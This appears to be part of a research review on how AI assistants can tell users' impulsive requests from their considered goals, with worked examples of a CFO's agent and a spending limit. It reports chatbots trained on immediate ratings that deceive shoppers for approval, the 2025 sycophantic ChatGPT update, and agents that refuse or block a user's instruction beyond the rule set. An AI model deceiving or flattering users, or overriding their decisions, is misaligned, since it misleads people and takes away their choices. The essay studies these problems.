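They also define an AI as manipulating or overriding someone's preferences when it pushes her towards situations in which her behaviour serves her reward function very badly. By that definition, the app that advertises the coat when the woman is tired is manipulating her if her reward function favours the flat, but helping her if it favours the coat. So a developer can't use the definition to work out which of her wants to trust, because he has to decide that before he can apply it.

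### Inferring weaknesses along with wants

Software can infer a person's goals despite this result if its designers specify in advance how people go wrong. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and temptation. Their program considers a large set of possible people, each with particular wants, beliefs, strength of discounting and randomness in their choices. For each possible person, it calculates how likely that person would be to take the observed actions, and then applies Bayes' rule:

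$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is one possible person, $a$ is the sequence of actions, and $P(\theta)$ is how plausible that person was before the program processed any actions.

Some of these possible people are hyperbolic discounters, who divide the value of a reward by one plus its delay. Like people with present bias, they may plan to wait for a larger reward and then take a smaller one when it is close.

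Evans and colleagues tested the program on simple maps of a neighbourhood. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. The program infers that either her choices are very random or she naively didn't expect to be tempted and likes the café somewhat more than donuts. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop. Her detour makes little sense if she prefers donuts or can easily walk past them, so it is evidence that she prefers the café and expects to give in if she gets too close to the donut shop.

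In another test, a person ate donuts twice and reached the café once, by the long route. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café. A version that did not account for temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts and treated the detour as random.

The strength of such an inference depends on how randomly people act. Suppose someone who prefers the café has a 70% chance of giving in to donuts on each of two days and a 50% chance of taking the detour on the third, while someone who prefers donuts has a 95% chance of buying them on each of the first two days and a 5% chance of taking the detour on the third. If both preferences are equally likely at first, observing two donut purchases and then a detour makes a preference for the café 84% likely. If people who prefer donuts act more randomly, with chances of 80% and 20%, that figure drops to 66%. Evans and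 colleagues likewise found that their program assigned a higher probability to a café preference when they set a lower initial probability on highly random behaviour.

The researchers also asked 50 people to judge the same three trips, and 54% said that the person preferred the café. This is close to the program's 59%, but the margin of error was 7 points, so it is also consistent with an even split. In a separate experiment, people who had already seen the walker go to the café twice, and who knew she was familiar with the area, rated temptation as the best explanation for a stop for donuts. Judges without that history more often suggested that she didn't know about a nearer donut shop or liked this one better. A banking assistant that has seen only one late purchase likewise has little reason to attribute it to temptation.

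Even if the program's inferences closely matched onlookers' judgements, both could be wrong about what a person wants. For example, onlookers may assume that anyone who visits both a vegetarian café and a donut shop really prefers the vegetarian food. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for later work.

Peysakhovich built a similar program around his dual-system model of the dieter. Simulated dieters moved around a grid that contained a donut and a kale smoothie. Overriding system 1 was so hard that dieters who started near the donut ate it, while those who started in the far corner walked around the donut to reach the kale. Ordinary software, which assumes one consistent set of wants, inferred that the dieters liked donuts and would have offered them a donut rather than nothing. A program with the right dual-system model correctly inferred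 that only system 1 liked donuts.

A dual-system model could still fail if it was the wrong version. In one version, system 1 anticipates that system 2 will keep resisting later, and in another it doesn't. When Peysakhovich applied the version without anticipation to people whose system 1 did anticipate, it made the same error as the ordinary software. The version with anticipation still put the snacks in the right order when applied to people whose system 1 didn't anticipate. Nobody had established which version is closer to real people.

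In other ways, the simulation made the task easier than it would be in practice. The program had data on 50 walks from every starting point, along with the true discount rates. A café's ordering app mostly records customers who are already near the donuts and misses those who walked around the block to avoid them.

### Looking at what lasts

The timing of people's visits may provide another clue. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, start from the idea that a useful visit to a website keeps bringing a person back for a long time, while a merely moreish visit prompts a quick return and then loses its effect. They represent this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of more events, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The rate at which someone visits at time $t$ is

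$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t}\left[m_i r_1 e^{-r_1(t - t_i)} + u_i r_2 e^{-r_2(t - t_i)}\right]$$

The person visits at a base rate $\mu$ that doesn't depend on earlier visits. A visit at time $t_i$ directly causes, on average, $m_i$ further visits through its moreishness and $u_i$ through its usefulness. The effect of moreishness fades at rate $r_1$, and the effect of usefulness fades at the slower rate $r_2$.

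Agarwal and colleagues mostly set $r_1 = 4$ and $r_2 = 1$ in their experiments. With time in days, the table compares a moreish visit ($m = 0.4$, $u = 0.1$) with a useful one ($m = 0.1$, $u = 0.4$).

| | After a moreish visit | After a useful visit |
|---|---|---|
| Extra visits per day, immediately | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| Extra visits per day, one day later | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Extra visits per day, two days later | 0.01 | 0.05 |
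| Total visits it directly causes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A company that counted only return visits couldn't tell the two apart, since each causes half a return visit on average. But most of the visits that follow the one that leaves people wanting more come within hours.

To learn which content has which effect, the program describes each item by known features, such as its subject, and gives each user two sets of tastes, one for what is moreish to them and one for what is useful. It then finds the tastes, and the rates at which the effects fade, that make the user's actual pattern of visits most likely. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, these estimates get arbitrarily close to the true values as the data grow.

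One of these assumptions is that the two effects fade at different rates. When the researchers made the rates equal, the program could no longer separate the two sets of tastes. Another is that what a user sees doesn't depend on when she visited before, but real feeds adapt to their users' activity. The method also needs a lot of data. In the experiment on fading rates, the program learned from 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, all from one simulated user. A person who opened an app 20 times a day would take 140 years to produce that many visits. The researchers suggest pooling similar users, which would help if those users have the same tastes.

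In the simulations, ranking content by a user's estimated useful tastes gave her the highest utility available. Ranking it by both sets of tastes together gave her about half as much when the two were even mildly opposed. But Agarwal and colleagues generated all the data from the same model they then fitted, so the experiments show that the program can recover a pattern its designers put there. They acknowledge that they hadn't tested the model in a real setting.

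Real users might also return for years for reasons unrelated to usefulness, and the model explicitly leaves out long-term addiction. In the phone experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, people paid to cut back still used the apps less several weeks after the payments stopped, so habits can last much longer than a day. The program could mistake such a habit for a considered preference. It could also undervalue a video on fixing a leaking tap, because the viewer has no reason to return once the tap is fixed.

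### Comparing quick and careful responses

Agarwal and colleagues rely on one signal, but most platforms record several. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, who modelled the well-meaning platform, later worked with the economist Jens Ludwig on how to use these signals. Their paper, *The Inversion Problem* (2023), describes a smart pantry that orders whatever its owner eats. He can't leave Doritos alone, so he used to buy only a few small bags. Because he finishes them quickly, the pantry starts ordering large ones. It predicts his eating very well, but he ends up with more Doritos than he wants.

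They call this an *inversion problem*, in which the designer cares about a mental state but has data only on the behaviour that state helped to produce. They compare such data to sonar. A submarine commander needs physics to convert a list of echo times into distances, and a designer similarly needs psychology to interpret records of behaviour.

One suggestion is to compare responses that take different amounts of thought. People may click on an article automatically, but reading it to the end is more likely to be a deliberate choice. Where the two responses differ, impulse probably plays a larger part. For example, the Facebook feed's bias towards users' own racial group didn't appear in the site's suggestions of new friends, where users choose more deliberately. In a laboratory version of a recommender, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

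A less automatic response can still be partly automatic, so a designer who wants the fully considered preference has to extrapolate. Suppose a site rates how automatic each response is from 0 to 1. Gossip gets 30% of clicks, which rate 0.9, and 20% of read-throughs, which rate 0.6. If the trend is linear, gossip would get 0% of fully deliberate choices. If gossip's share stays the same below 0.6, it would get 20%. The site has no data on fully deliberate choices, so it needs a psychological theory to decide between 0% and 20%. The ratings may also be wrong. For example, a site might rate long comments as deliberate, but people sometimes write them because they are furious.

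Companies could also survey a small group carefully and apply what they learn to everyone else. If 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and 18-year-old athletes mostly don't, the pantry could treat the two groups differently. That would suit most people better than one rule for everybody, but it would annoy 50-year-olds who don't regret eating them. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues accept that such methods will be imperfect, but they think it would help even if the pantry only treated crisps as an uncertain case and vegetables as a clear one.

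Recording the circumstances of a choice would help too. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift, yet developers who train software on their diagnoses typically don't record how long each doctor had been working. An agent that handles a CFO's approvals could easily keep such a record.

### More direct measures

Researchers can try to measure considered preferences instead of inferring them from ordinary behaviour, for instance by having people choose in advance. This captures what someone wants while the temptation is distant, and the choice has real consequences if it is hard to undo. When people chose snacks for the following week, most picked fruit. But hunger can still affect an advance choice. Office workers ordered less healthy food for the next week if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were hungry. An advance choice also can't reflect anything the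 person learns later, such as that her old coat leaks.

When asked about their ideal preferences, people may describe aspirations that never affect what they do. *Social desirability*, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, can also distort the results. Suppose 30% of people would truly like to read less gossip, and half of the others say so because it sounds better. The survey result would then be 65%. Anonymity reduces this problem, but not when people are also trying to impress themselves. In their work on attitudes to risk, Clatterbuck and colleagues report that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones and that different ways of asking give inconsistent results. Ideal preferences are supposed to differ from what people usually do, so failing to predict behaviour doesn't discredit them. Inconsistent answers are a more serious problem, because the researcher has to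 decide which ones to believe.

People who rate a purchase later can take its consequences into account. After a month, the woman knows how warm the coat is and how far behind her savings are. But her rating will also reflect events nobody could have foreseen. If she has lost her job in the meantime, she may call the purchase foolish even though it was reasonable at the time. *Hindsight bias* makes this worse, because people who know how something turned out tend to think they could have predicted it. She may also rate the purchase too highly, since people like to defend what they have paid for.

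Unprompted regret is good evidence of a conflict, but it is one-sided. People will tell an assistant about some of the bad late purchases it allowed, but seldom about the good ones it blocked, such as a coat they would have worn happily for ten years. If a company counted only complaints, blocking would look better than it is.

Willingness to pay for limits is harder to fake. Participants in the phone experiment would have given up money to keep their time limits. Peysakhovich points out that a person who could simply carry out her plans would never pay to remove her own options, as people do when they hire a trainer to get them out of bed at six. But people can have other reasons to pay, such as a man who locks up his savings so that his brother can't ask to borrow them. A refusal to pay is also unclear evidence. The person may have no conflict between his impulses and his plans, he may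 be short of money, or he may be naive about his self-control and especially need the limit.

Several measures that agree are better evidence than one if their errors are independent. A man who is ashamed of reading gossip may say he would ideally read less of it, rate last week's gossip poorly and report regret, all because of that shame. Seeing whether he is willing to pay for a blocker would be a better check than asking him a fourth question.

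All these measures can fail when the system has already changed what a person wants. The man whose assistant gradually reduced his ten evening activities to one might choose that activity in advance, call it ideal and look back on it without regret. To detect the change, a researcher would need a record of his preferences from before he had the assistant, or a randomly chosen comparison group that went without one.

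### Scoring assistants on agency

Some evaluators score the assistant's behaviour instead of trying to measure the user's preferences. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models from five developers on how well they support human agency, which it defines as the capacity to "willfully shape their future by taking action". The benchmark covers six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries.

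OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the users' messages and selected suitable ones, and the final benchmark has 500 messages for each behaviour. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded the replies by deducting points from 10 according to a list of faults. In one message, a statistics student asks for help working out why a figure keeps falling and asks not to be told the answer. A reply that explains the answer loses 7 points for that alone.

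The messages about important decisions are the most relevant to conflicts within a person. In each, a user asks the model to make a major choice, says that she will act on the reply, and gives a reason for handing the choice over, such as stress. An assistant scores well by leaving the decision with the user. Most models hesitated but then recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% and xAI's 17.8%. Leaving the decision with the user may protect her if she is asking in a panic, but it would work against her considered preference if she had decided a month earlier, after careful thought, to hand such decisions to someone else. The messages have no history, so neither the model nor the grader could know whether her request was impulsive or considered.

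The messages about values test almost the opposite skill. A user cares more about something odd, such as palindromes, than about money, and the model loses points if it steers her towards the money. Anthropic's models, the best overall, came last here with 25.1%, while Meta's led with 56.2%. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that xAI's models did well on the four behaviours that mostly involve following instructions and worst on the two that most require resisting them. A developer therefore can't do well on the whole benchmark just by making a model more obedient or more protective in general.

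The standard in these tests is the researchers' own interpretation of philosophical and scientific theories of agency. To check the grading, they had 468 people assess 900 replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while one person's agreement with the rest averaged only 0.32. Sturgeon and colleagues reasonably take this as support for using o3 as a grader over any single crowdworker. The low figure for people also suggests that they share little of a common standard for the grader to match.

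They acknowledge that their criteria are disputed. For example, a model loses points if it agrees to be someone's companion, though some people would see nothing wrong with that in a product designed for companionship. They advise developers not to use the scores as a target. The newest models they tested include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so the results apply to assistants available in 2025. Newer models didn't always support agency better. On social boundaries, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90%, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

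Replies to single messages can't show what happens to a person over a year. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes measuring whether users keep their skills, make fewer attempts on their own, become distressed when the agent is unavailable or start to prefer it to human support. It notes that these measures need baselines. Suppose users handled ten tasks a month alone before they had an agent and seven a year later. If similar people without an agent dropped from ten to eight, the agent accounts for only one of the three lost tasks.

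The evaluator would still have to judge whether that one task matters. If it was a tax return the user had always hated doing, she may have handed it over after careful thought. One proposed warning sign is that a user repeatedly delegates decisions she "could reasonably make" herself, which also requires someone to judge what is reasonable.

### A request with and without an earlier commitment

An evaluator could test whether an assistant notices when a user's request conflicts with a goal she set earlier. In both versions of the test, a woman asks at 11:30 p.m. to lift her spending limit so she can buy a £180 coat. In the conflict version, she set the limit that morning because she is saving for a flat and knows she buys on impulse. In the comparison version, the bank gives every customer the same limit, and she spent the morning asking about exchange rates. The two conversations should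 be about equally long, so that length doesn't affect the result.

The evaluator then counts how often the assistant asks a question or mentions a reason to wait before it acts. Three imaginary assistants might score as follows.

| Assistant | Pauses without the commitment | Pauses with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the latest request | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| Doubts everyone | 80% | 85% | 5 points |
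| Responds to the commitment | 10% | 75% | 65 points |

Comparing the versions shows that the assistant that doubts everyone treats the woman almost the same whether or not she has asked for help with her impulses. If the evaluator ran only the conflict version, that assistant would look best. With 200 conversations per version, the margin of error on each difference is 6 to 8 points, so the differences of 2 and 5 points could both be due to chance.

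This test avoids much of the identification problem because the woman has stated her earlier preference and her reason for it. The evaluator doesn't have to work out whether she truly prefers the flat, and the assistant can still score well if it lifts the limit after she answers its question. But the test rests on the normative assumption that a commitment someone made to restrain herself deserves at least a mention.

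Changing small details of the case would show whether the assistant understands the commitment or only reacts to its existence. If the woman set the limit in case someone stole her card, the assistant should check who is asking and needn't bring up the flat. If she explains that her old coat leaks, it should have less reason to press her.

The evaluator should also test the reverse order, with the rash instruction first. For example, a man who is drunk and furious might tell his assistant never to put through his sister's calls, whatever he says later, and then ask for them again the next morning when he is sober. If the assistant resists his new request as much as it resists the woman with the coat, it has only learned to side with the earlier instruction.

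## Whether design can serve considered goals without overruling the person

An assistant that notices a conflict between a request and an earlier commitment still has to decide what to do. Schrage's CFO is a useful case because both instructions are on record. The CFO asked the assistant to flag any supplier renewal above 5% before accepting it, then at 11 p.m. told it to push one through. Suppose the threshold refers to the price rise, the contract costs $400,000 a year and the supplier wants 9% more. Signing would add $36,000 a year, $16,000 more than a 5% rise would.

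### Five responses to the CFO

The agent could comply without comment, refuse, delay the signature until 9 a.m., ask what has changed since the CFO set the rule, or record the conflict and proceed. Each option fits some of the rival views better than others.

| Response | Does it respect present choice? | Does it serve considered preferences? | Does it avoid favouring one self? |
|---|---|---|---|
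| Comply silently | Yes | Only by luck | No, the late self wins |
| Refuse | No | Only if the CFO would still hold out for less | No, the earlier self wins |
| Delay until 9 a.m. | Only if the CFO agreed to delays beforehand | Yes, if the offer is still open | No, the morning self gets the last word |
| Ask what has changed | Yes, if any answer is enough | Often, since the CFO can reconsider | More than the others, though it favours a self that can give reasons |
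| Record and proceed | Yes | Weakly, since the review comes after the signature | Partly, though the late self gets the contract |

The CFO asked the agent to flag expensive renewals, not to block them. Refusing to sign would enforce a stricter rule than the CFO set, and signing without comment would break the rule. If the agent asks a question first, it follows the earlier instruction and can still sign the contract that night, so the two instructions conflict much less than they seem to. The woman with the coat asked for a block, so her assistant has less discretion.

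People who think adults may change their minds without justifying it can accept the question, as long as "because I've decided" counts as an answer. Defenders of considered preferences will want the question to come before the person signs a contract, because the contract will still be binding when they read the log later.

Whether the agent should delay depends on the likely gain and the risk of losing the offer. Suppose there is a 30% chance that, after a night's sleep, the CFO would hold out for 5% and get it. Waiting is then worth an average of $4,800 in the first year. If there is also a 2% chance that the offer will lapse overnight, and replacing the supplier would cost $100,000, waiting has an expected cost of $2,000 and is worthwhile. If the chance of a lapse is 10%, the expected cost is $10,000 and the agent shouldn't wait. Asking takes about a minute in either case, so the best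 default is probably to ask once, accept the answer and keep a record.

The money also belongs to the company, which may require a second signature on large contracts. An agent that refuses for that reason is protecting the company from a mistake, whether the CFO made it on impulse or after careful thought.

### Training on later judgements

An agent's behaviour depends partly on what its developer rewarded during training. *Position*, a 2026 paper on language models and well-being, argues that ratings from a single session are easy to collect but give too much weight to soothing, agreeable answers. A CFO who wants an empty queue at 11 p.m. will probably rate an agent that silently complies above one that asks a question.

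*Hindsight feedback* is a rating that someone gives after seeing the consequences of an AI's help, or a simulation of them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots on simulated hindsight. They argue that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can distort the prediction. In symbols, the two kinds of rating track different averages of the user's utility $U$:

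$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}[U(s)]$$

Here $s$ is the true state of the world, such as what a television can do. The rater's beliefs about it after the conversation are $b$, and the simulator's beliefs are $w$. The chatbot can influence $b$ but not $w$, as long as the simulator doesn't use the conversation to work out the facts. The simulator may still be wrong about the television, but the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

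Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Liang and colleagues score a purchase as −1 if it fails the customer's requirement, 1 if it is the cheapest option that meets it, and less than 1 if it meets the requirement but she overpays. Buying nothing scores 0. If the chatbot tells her the truth, she buys nothing and scores 0. If it falsely claims that the cheapest model has 8K, and she is 90% sure it is right, she expects a score of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$ and may rate the chatbot highly. Her actual score is −1, which she discovers when the television arrives, so a hindsight rating would punish the lie that an immediate rating rewards.

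The researchers tested this on advice about shopping, restaurants and university courses. In each scenario, the chatbot had access to the prices and eight features of three options, but the customer had to ask about the features. A larger language model simulated the customer and supplied 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. Training chatbots on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered utility, while training them on hindsight ratings raised both.

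Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the help of one of two chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
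| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to return the item | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the chatbots apart at first, so immediate ratings would have given a developer no reason to choose the better one. But the experiment is about false beliefs, not temptation. The researchers told each participant what the product had to do, and no one wanted a feature such as 8K resolution and later changed their mind. Their mathematical model has the same limit, because it assumes each user has a single fixed set of preferences.

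The CFO already knows that the price is rising by 9%. A simulation could show how the extra $36,000 would affect the annual budget, but a developer would still have to decide whose judgment of that effect counts, and the CFO's own might change from relief the next morning to annoyance at the end of the quarter. Liang and colleagues also accept that long chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

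Developers can also ask people to rate a chatbot's help after they have seen its consequences. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks for one rating immediately and another when the person opens an email that seems related to the chatbot's help. Over two weeks, eight participants produced 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 fell. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy was no longer in force.

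The study is exploratory. The researchers compared five kinds of rating, and only the change in trust was statistically significant, at $p = 0.045$. If none of the effects were real, five independent tests would still produce at least one result below 0.05 about 23% of the time. Homework made up 69% of the conversations, and few homework questions involve a conflict between impulse and plan. But the method would suit the renewal, since the agent could ask the CFO about it when the first invoice arrives.

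Some signals called "hindsight" come much sooner. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes training a model on users' next messages. If someone asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph and complains, the model re-evaluates its first answer in light of the complaint and makes the unwanted words less likely. This corrects misunderstandings, but it could do harm in the CFO's case, because the natural reply to a flag at 11 p.m. is "just sign it", which would train the agent to stop flagging.

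### How much weight to give immediate approval

A developer doesn't have to discard immediate ratings to benefit from later ones. Suppose silent compliance earns 0.9 immediately and 0.4 a month later, while a question earns 0.6 immediately and 0.8 later. If immediate ratings have weight $w$ in training and later ones have the rest, the question scores higher when

$$0.6w + 0.8(1-w) > 0.9w + 0.4(1-w)$$

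which is true when $w$ is below about 0.57. With these numbers, the developer could give immediate approval half the weight and still train an agent that asks. The sycophantic ChatGPT update of 2025 illustrates the risk of letting that weight grow without checking what it does.

Immediate ratings are useful for judging whether an answer was clear or followed the requested format, and they are easier to get. Gebreegziabher and colleagues obtained both ratings for only 39% of the conversations they recorded, even though they paid their participants. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes going beyond ratings by measuring effects such as lost skills and using those measurements to set rewards or limits in training. That would help only if developers could measure the effects well enough that a model couldn't improve its score without helping anyone.

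### Personal reward models from conversation

Besides looking back at how a decision turned out, a system can talk with the person beforehand to establish what they are trying to achieve. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that holds such conversations and uses them to make a reward model for each person.

The system shows the user a few varied examples of an agent's behaviour and asks what is good or bad about each. A language model then guesses which features the user is relying on, suggests others and asks whether they matter. Users can revise their earlier judgements if answering these questions changes their mind. The system next asks about the example it finds hardest to classify. A language model then uses the whole conversation to judge new examples as the user would.

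In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent was gathering apples "respectfully" in a simple game with four orchards. The reflective system matched their later judgements with 68% accuracy, against 59% for a version without the reflective conversation. In the other study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas, and accuracy was 65% with the reflective conversation and 53% without it. The second result is less certain, because the confidence interval for the gain ran from 4 to 27 percentage points. An ordinary neural network reached 79% on the car dilemmas when it had 30 labelled examples from each person, while the conversations used six.

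People disagreed a lot about respect, and a network trained on everyone's judgements together did no better than guessing. This is a good reason to build personal models for values people disagree about. In a conversation of similar length, about 15 minutes, an agent might learn that the CFO's 5% rule is meant to discourage lazy renewals, not to apply to the payroll system. The agent could then sign the payroll renewal with a short note and question a 9% rise for office plants.

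But several participants also revised their idea of respect during the conversations, after reading the system's suggestions. Participants judged the test examples after the conversation, so some of the improvement may have come from people moving towards the system's account of them. Blair and colleagues interpret the changes as refinement, which may be right, but they didn't test whether participants held the same views a week later. Neither study involved a temptation, so they can't show whether a model built when someone is calm would represent them fairly when they are tempted.

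### Charters, escrow and measures of drift

Schrage's proposals apply when someone is using an agent, so they don't require a new model. One is a *charter*, a set of standing instructions about what the agent should do, what it should question and when it must ask permission. His sample charter for a CFO forbids the agent to assume that the latest instruction automatically overrides earlier commitments. When they conflict, the agent must show the earlier commitment, the proposed action, the evidence and the financial consequences.

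For important decisions, the charter also tells the agent to ask which has changed, an assumption, the criterion for success, a constraint or a trade-off, rather than just ask for confirmation. If nothing has changed, the agent should make that clear. The CFO might answer that changing suppliers would take six months, a constraint nobody had considered when setting the rule.

*Reflective escrow* is stricter. The agent finishes the work but holds the result until the person submits a revised prompt that changes at least one of those four things, not just the wording. A CFO who can't explain the override would still get the contract signed under the charter, with a note that nothing had changed. Escrow would block the contract, so for that CFO it works as a refusal. Schrage would use escrow only for conflicts with serious consequences, but being unable to proceed also matters most in those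 cases.

He also proposes several measures of how a person and an agent interact. Suppose the agent first recommends accepting the 9% rise. The CFO decides in the afternoon to hold out for 5%, but signs at 9% at 11 p.m.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revision distance | The agent's first suggestion and the CFO's decision | 4 percentage points |
| Commitment drift | The CFO's decision on record and what happened | 4 percentage points |
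| Net drift | The agent's first suggestion and what happened | 0 |

Net drift alone would suggest that the CFO accepted the agent's advice without thinking. The other two measures show that the CFO changed the plan and later abandoned the change. The *deference rate* is the share of recommendations a person accepts unchanged, so a CFO who revises one of seventeen has a deference rate of about 94%.

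Schrage compares these figures to a heart rate, which a doctor has to interpret. High commitment drift might reflect fatigue, or it might mean that the CFO learned at 10 p.m. that a rival supplier had gone bankrupt. Schrage would therefore record how each change of mind turned out, to learn which kinds improve decisions. The distances are also much easier to calculate for prices than for the tone of an email to a colleague.

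His working paper reports no trial of charters, escrow or the measures, so there is no evidence yet that they improve anyone's decisions. A company could test them cheaply by randomly assigning managers to an agent that complies, one that records conflicts or one that asks about them, then comparing the prices the managers paid, the deals they lost and what they thought of their decisions three months later.

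### Commitment devices and cooling-off periods

The CFO could also set a rule that any override after 9 p.m. takes effect the next morning. This is a commitment device with a cooling-off period. Much of the objection to delay doesn't apply here, because the CFO has chosen the delay for these occasions.

In the phone experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, most participants with the option kept time limits that they could loosen only from the next day, which suggests that people will use such arrangements. But the limits were free and the participants had volunteered for a study of phone use, so a smaller share of an AI agent's users might choose a delay.

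The people who most need a delay may be the least likely to ask for one, because they may not recognise their own present bias. A developer could reach them by switching on the delay for everyone and letting users turn it off during the day. Users would still have the final choice, but the developer would decide which hours and actions deserve caution.

A cooling-off period can also come after the action. If the supplier lets the company cancel until 10 a.m., the agent can sign at night, as instructed, and remind the CFO in the morning while there is still time to cancel. This doesn't work for a payment that the recipient can spend at once, or for an angry email.

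### How far ahead a user must look to steer an algorithm

Agents that learn from their users' behaviour create a further problem, because each late approval may teach the agent to expect more late approvals. Ali Shirali's *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* calculates what it takes for a user to correct such a system.

A woman's video app can show her tempting videos, each worth 8 to her on reflection, or better ones worth 10. The tempting ones hold her attention longer, so the algorithm shows her those. Many other users do like them best, so the algorithm will keep showing them to her until she behaves differently from those users. If she skips one, she gets nothing that round, but the algorithm learns what kind of user she is and shows her the better videos from then on.

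Let $\gamma$ be the weight she gives to the next round compared with the present one. Watching tempting videos indefinitely is worth $8/(1-\gamma)$ to her, and skipping one to get better videos is worth $10\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Skipping is therefore worthwhile only if $\gamma$ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which has to satisfy

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

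where $r_b$ is the value of a better video and $r_a$ that of a tempting one. Here, she has to look more than 5 rounds ahead. If the tempting videos were worth 9.5, she would have to look 20 rounds ahead, because the improvement would take longer to repay the round she gave up. With a shorter horizon, she keeps watching and the algorithm has no reason to change.

Shirali then adds a button that lets her signal disinterest at a small cost, $c$. With the button, she doesn't have to skip every tempting video to show what kind of user she is. If $k$ is the time a better video holds her divided by the time a tempting one does, the required horizon falls to

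$$\frac{r_b - k r_a + c}{r_b - r_a}$$

If tempting videos hold her twice as long, $k$ is 0.5. With $c = 1$, the horizon is $(10 - 4 + 1)/2 = 3.5$ rounds, 30% shorter than before. If they hold her ten times as long and $c$ is 0.4, the horizon is 4.8 rounds, only 4% shorter. The button therefore helps least with the most absorbing content, where she probably needs it most.

This result is theoretical, and Shirali does not test it on user data. The model assumes that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves, that the user knows what each video is worth to her, and that her reflective side always decides whether to start watching. A tired CFO has less control than that. Still, a similar button would be easy to add to an agent. The CFO could mark the renewal as an exception, and the agent would sign it without inferring that 9% is usually acceptable.

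### What the developers' policies say

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to treat users. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude as a move away from a simple list of rules. Under the constitution, Claude should not optimise for engagement or serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, but it should also respect their right to make decisions within their own purview. Claude would have to weigh both principles at 11 p.m., and together they favour raising the conflict and then accepting the CFO's decision.

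OpenAI's Model Spec uses a chain of command in which OpenAI's instructions come first, then developers', then users'. OpenAI says it chose this approach because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. When it announced an earlier version, OpenAI said its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda, but also work to understand their goals and give critical feedback. That guidance would support asking the CFO a question.

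In the versions of the Model Spec published in 2025, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one at the same level if the two conflict. Under that rule alone, the instruction the CFO types at 11 p.m. would override an earlier one. But a company that builds its own agent can put the 5% rule in the developer's instructions, which outrank the user's. The chain of command can therefore serve as a commitment device if someone sets it up in advance.

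These are statements of intent. Anthropic says the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. The available measurements can't test the constitution, because *HumanAgencyBench* and the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations both used data from 2025. Publishing a commitment also doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. OpenAI had already published its commitment to critical feedback when it released the sycophantic update in April 2025.

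### Old rules, unread prompts and easier products

A system that protects people's commitments can hold them to ones that no longer make sense. Schrage warns about an agent that freezes a snapshot of its user and keeps the person from changing. Suppose the CFO set the 5% rule when suppliers were asking for 2% or 3%, and most now ask for 7%. Enforcing the old rule through escrow would obstruct ordinary business. An expiry date would help, as would a prompt to review the rule once the CFO has overridden it several times for good reasons. Recording the conflict and proceeding carries little of this risk, since an outdated rule then produces only an unnecessary note.

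Out-of-date rules also produce too many prompts. If only one flagged renewal in twenty is a mistake, the CFO will learn to dismiss flags. A question about what has changed is harder to click through than a request for confirmation, but a tired person can type "strategic supplier" every time, or have another AI model write a convincing reason. The agent should save its questions for large or irreversible decisions. A company could check whether people read the questions by occasionally inserting a renewal with an obvious error, such as an extra zero in the price, and counting how many people catch it.

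Users may also leave for a product that asks fewer questions. Schrage concedes that agents that simply do things may win in the market. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues is mildly encouraging, since people rated the more honest chatbot almost as highly as the other before they knew the outcome. But honesty about a television doesn't frustrate a momentary wish the way a delay does. When Khambatta and colleagues recommended articles that people would ideally want to read, fewer people chose to read them.

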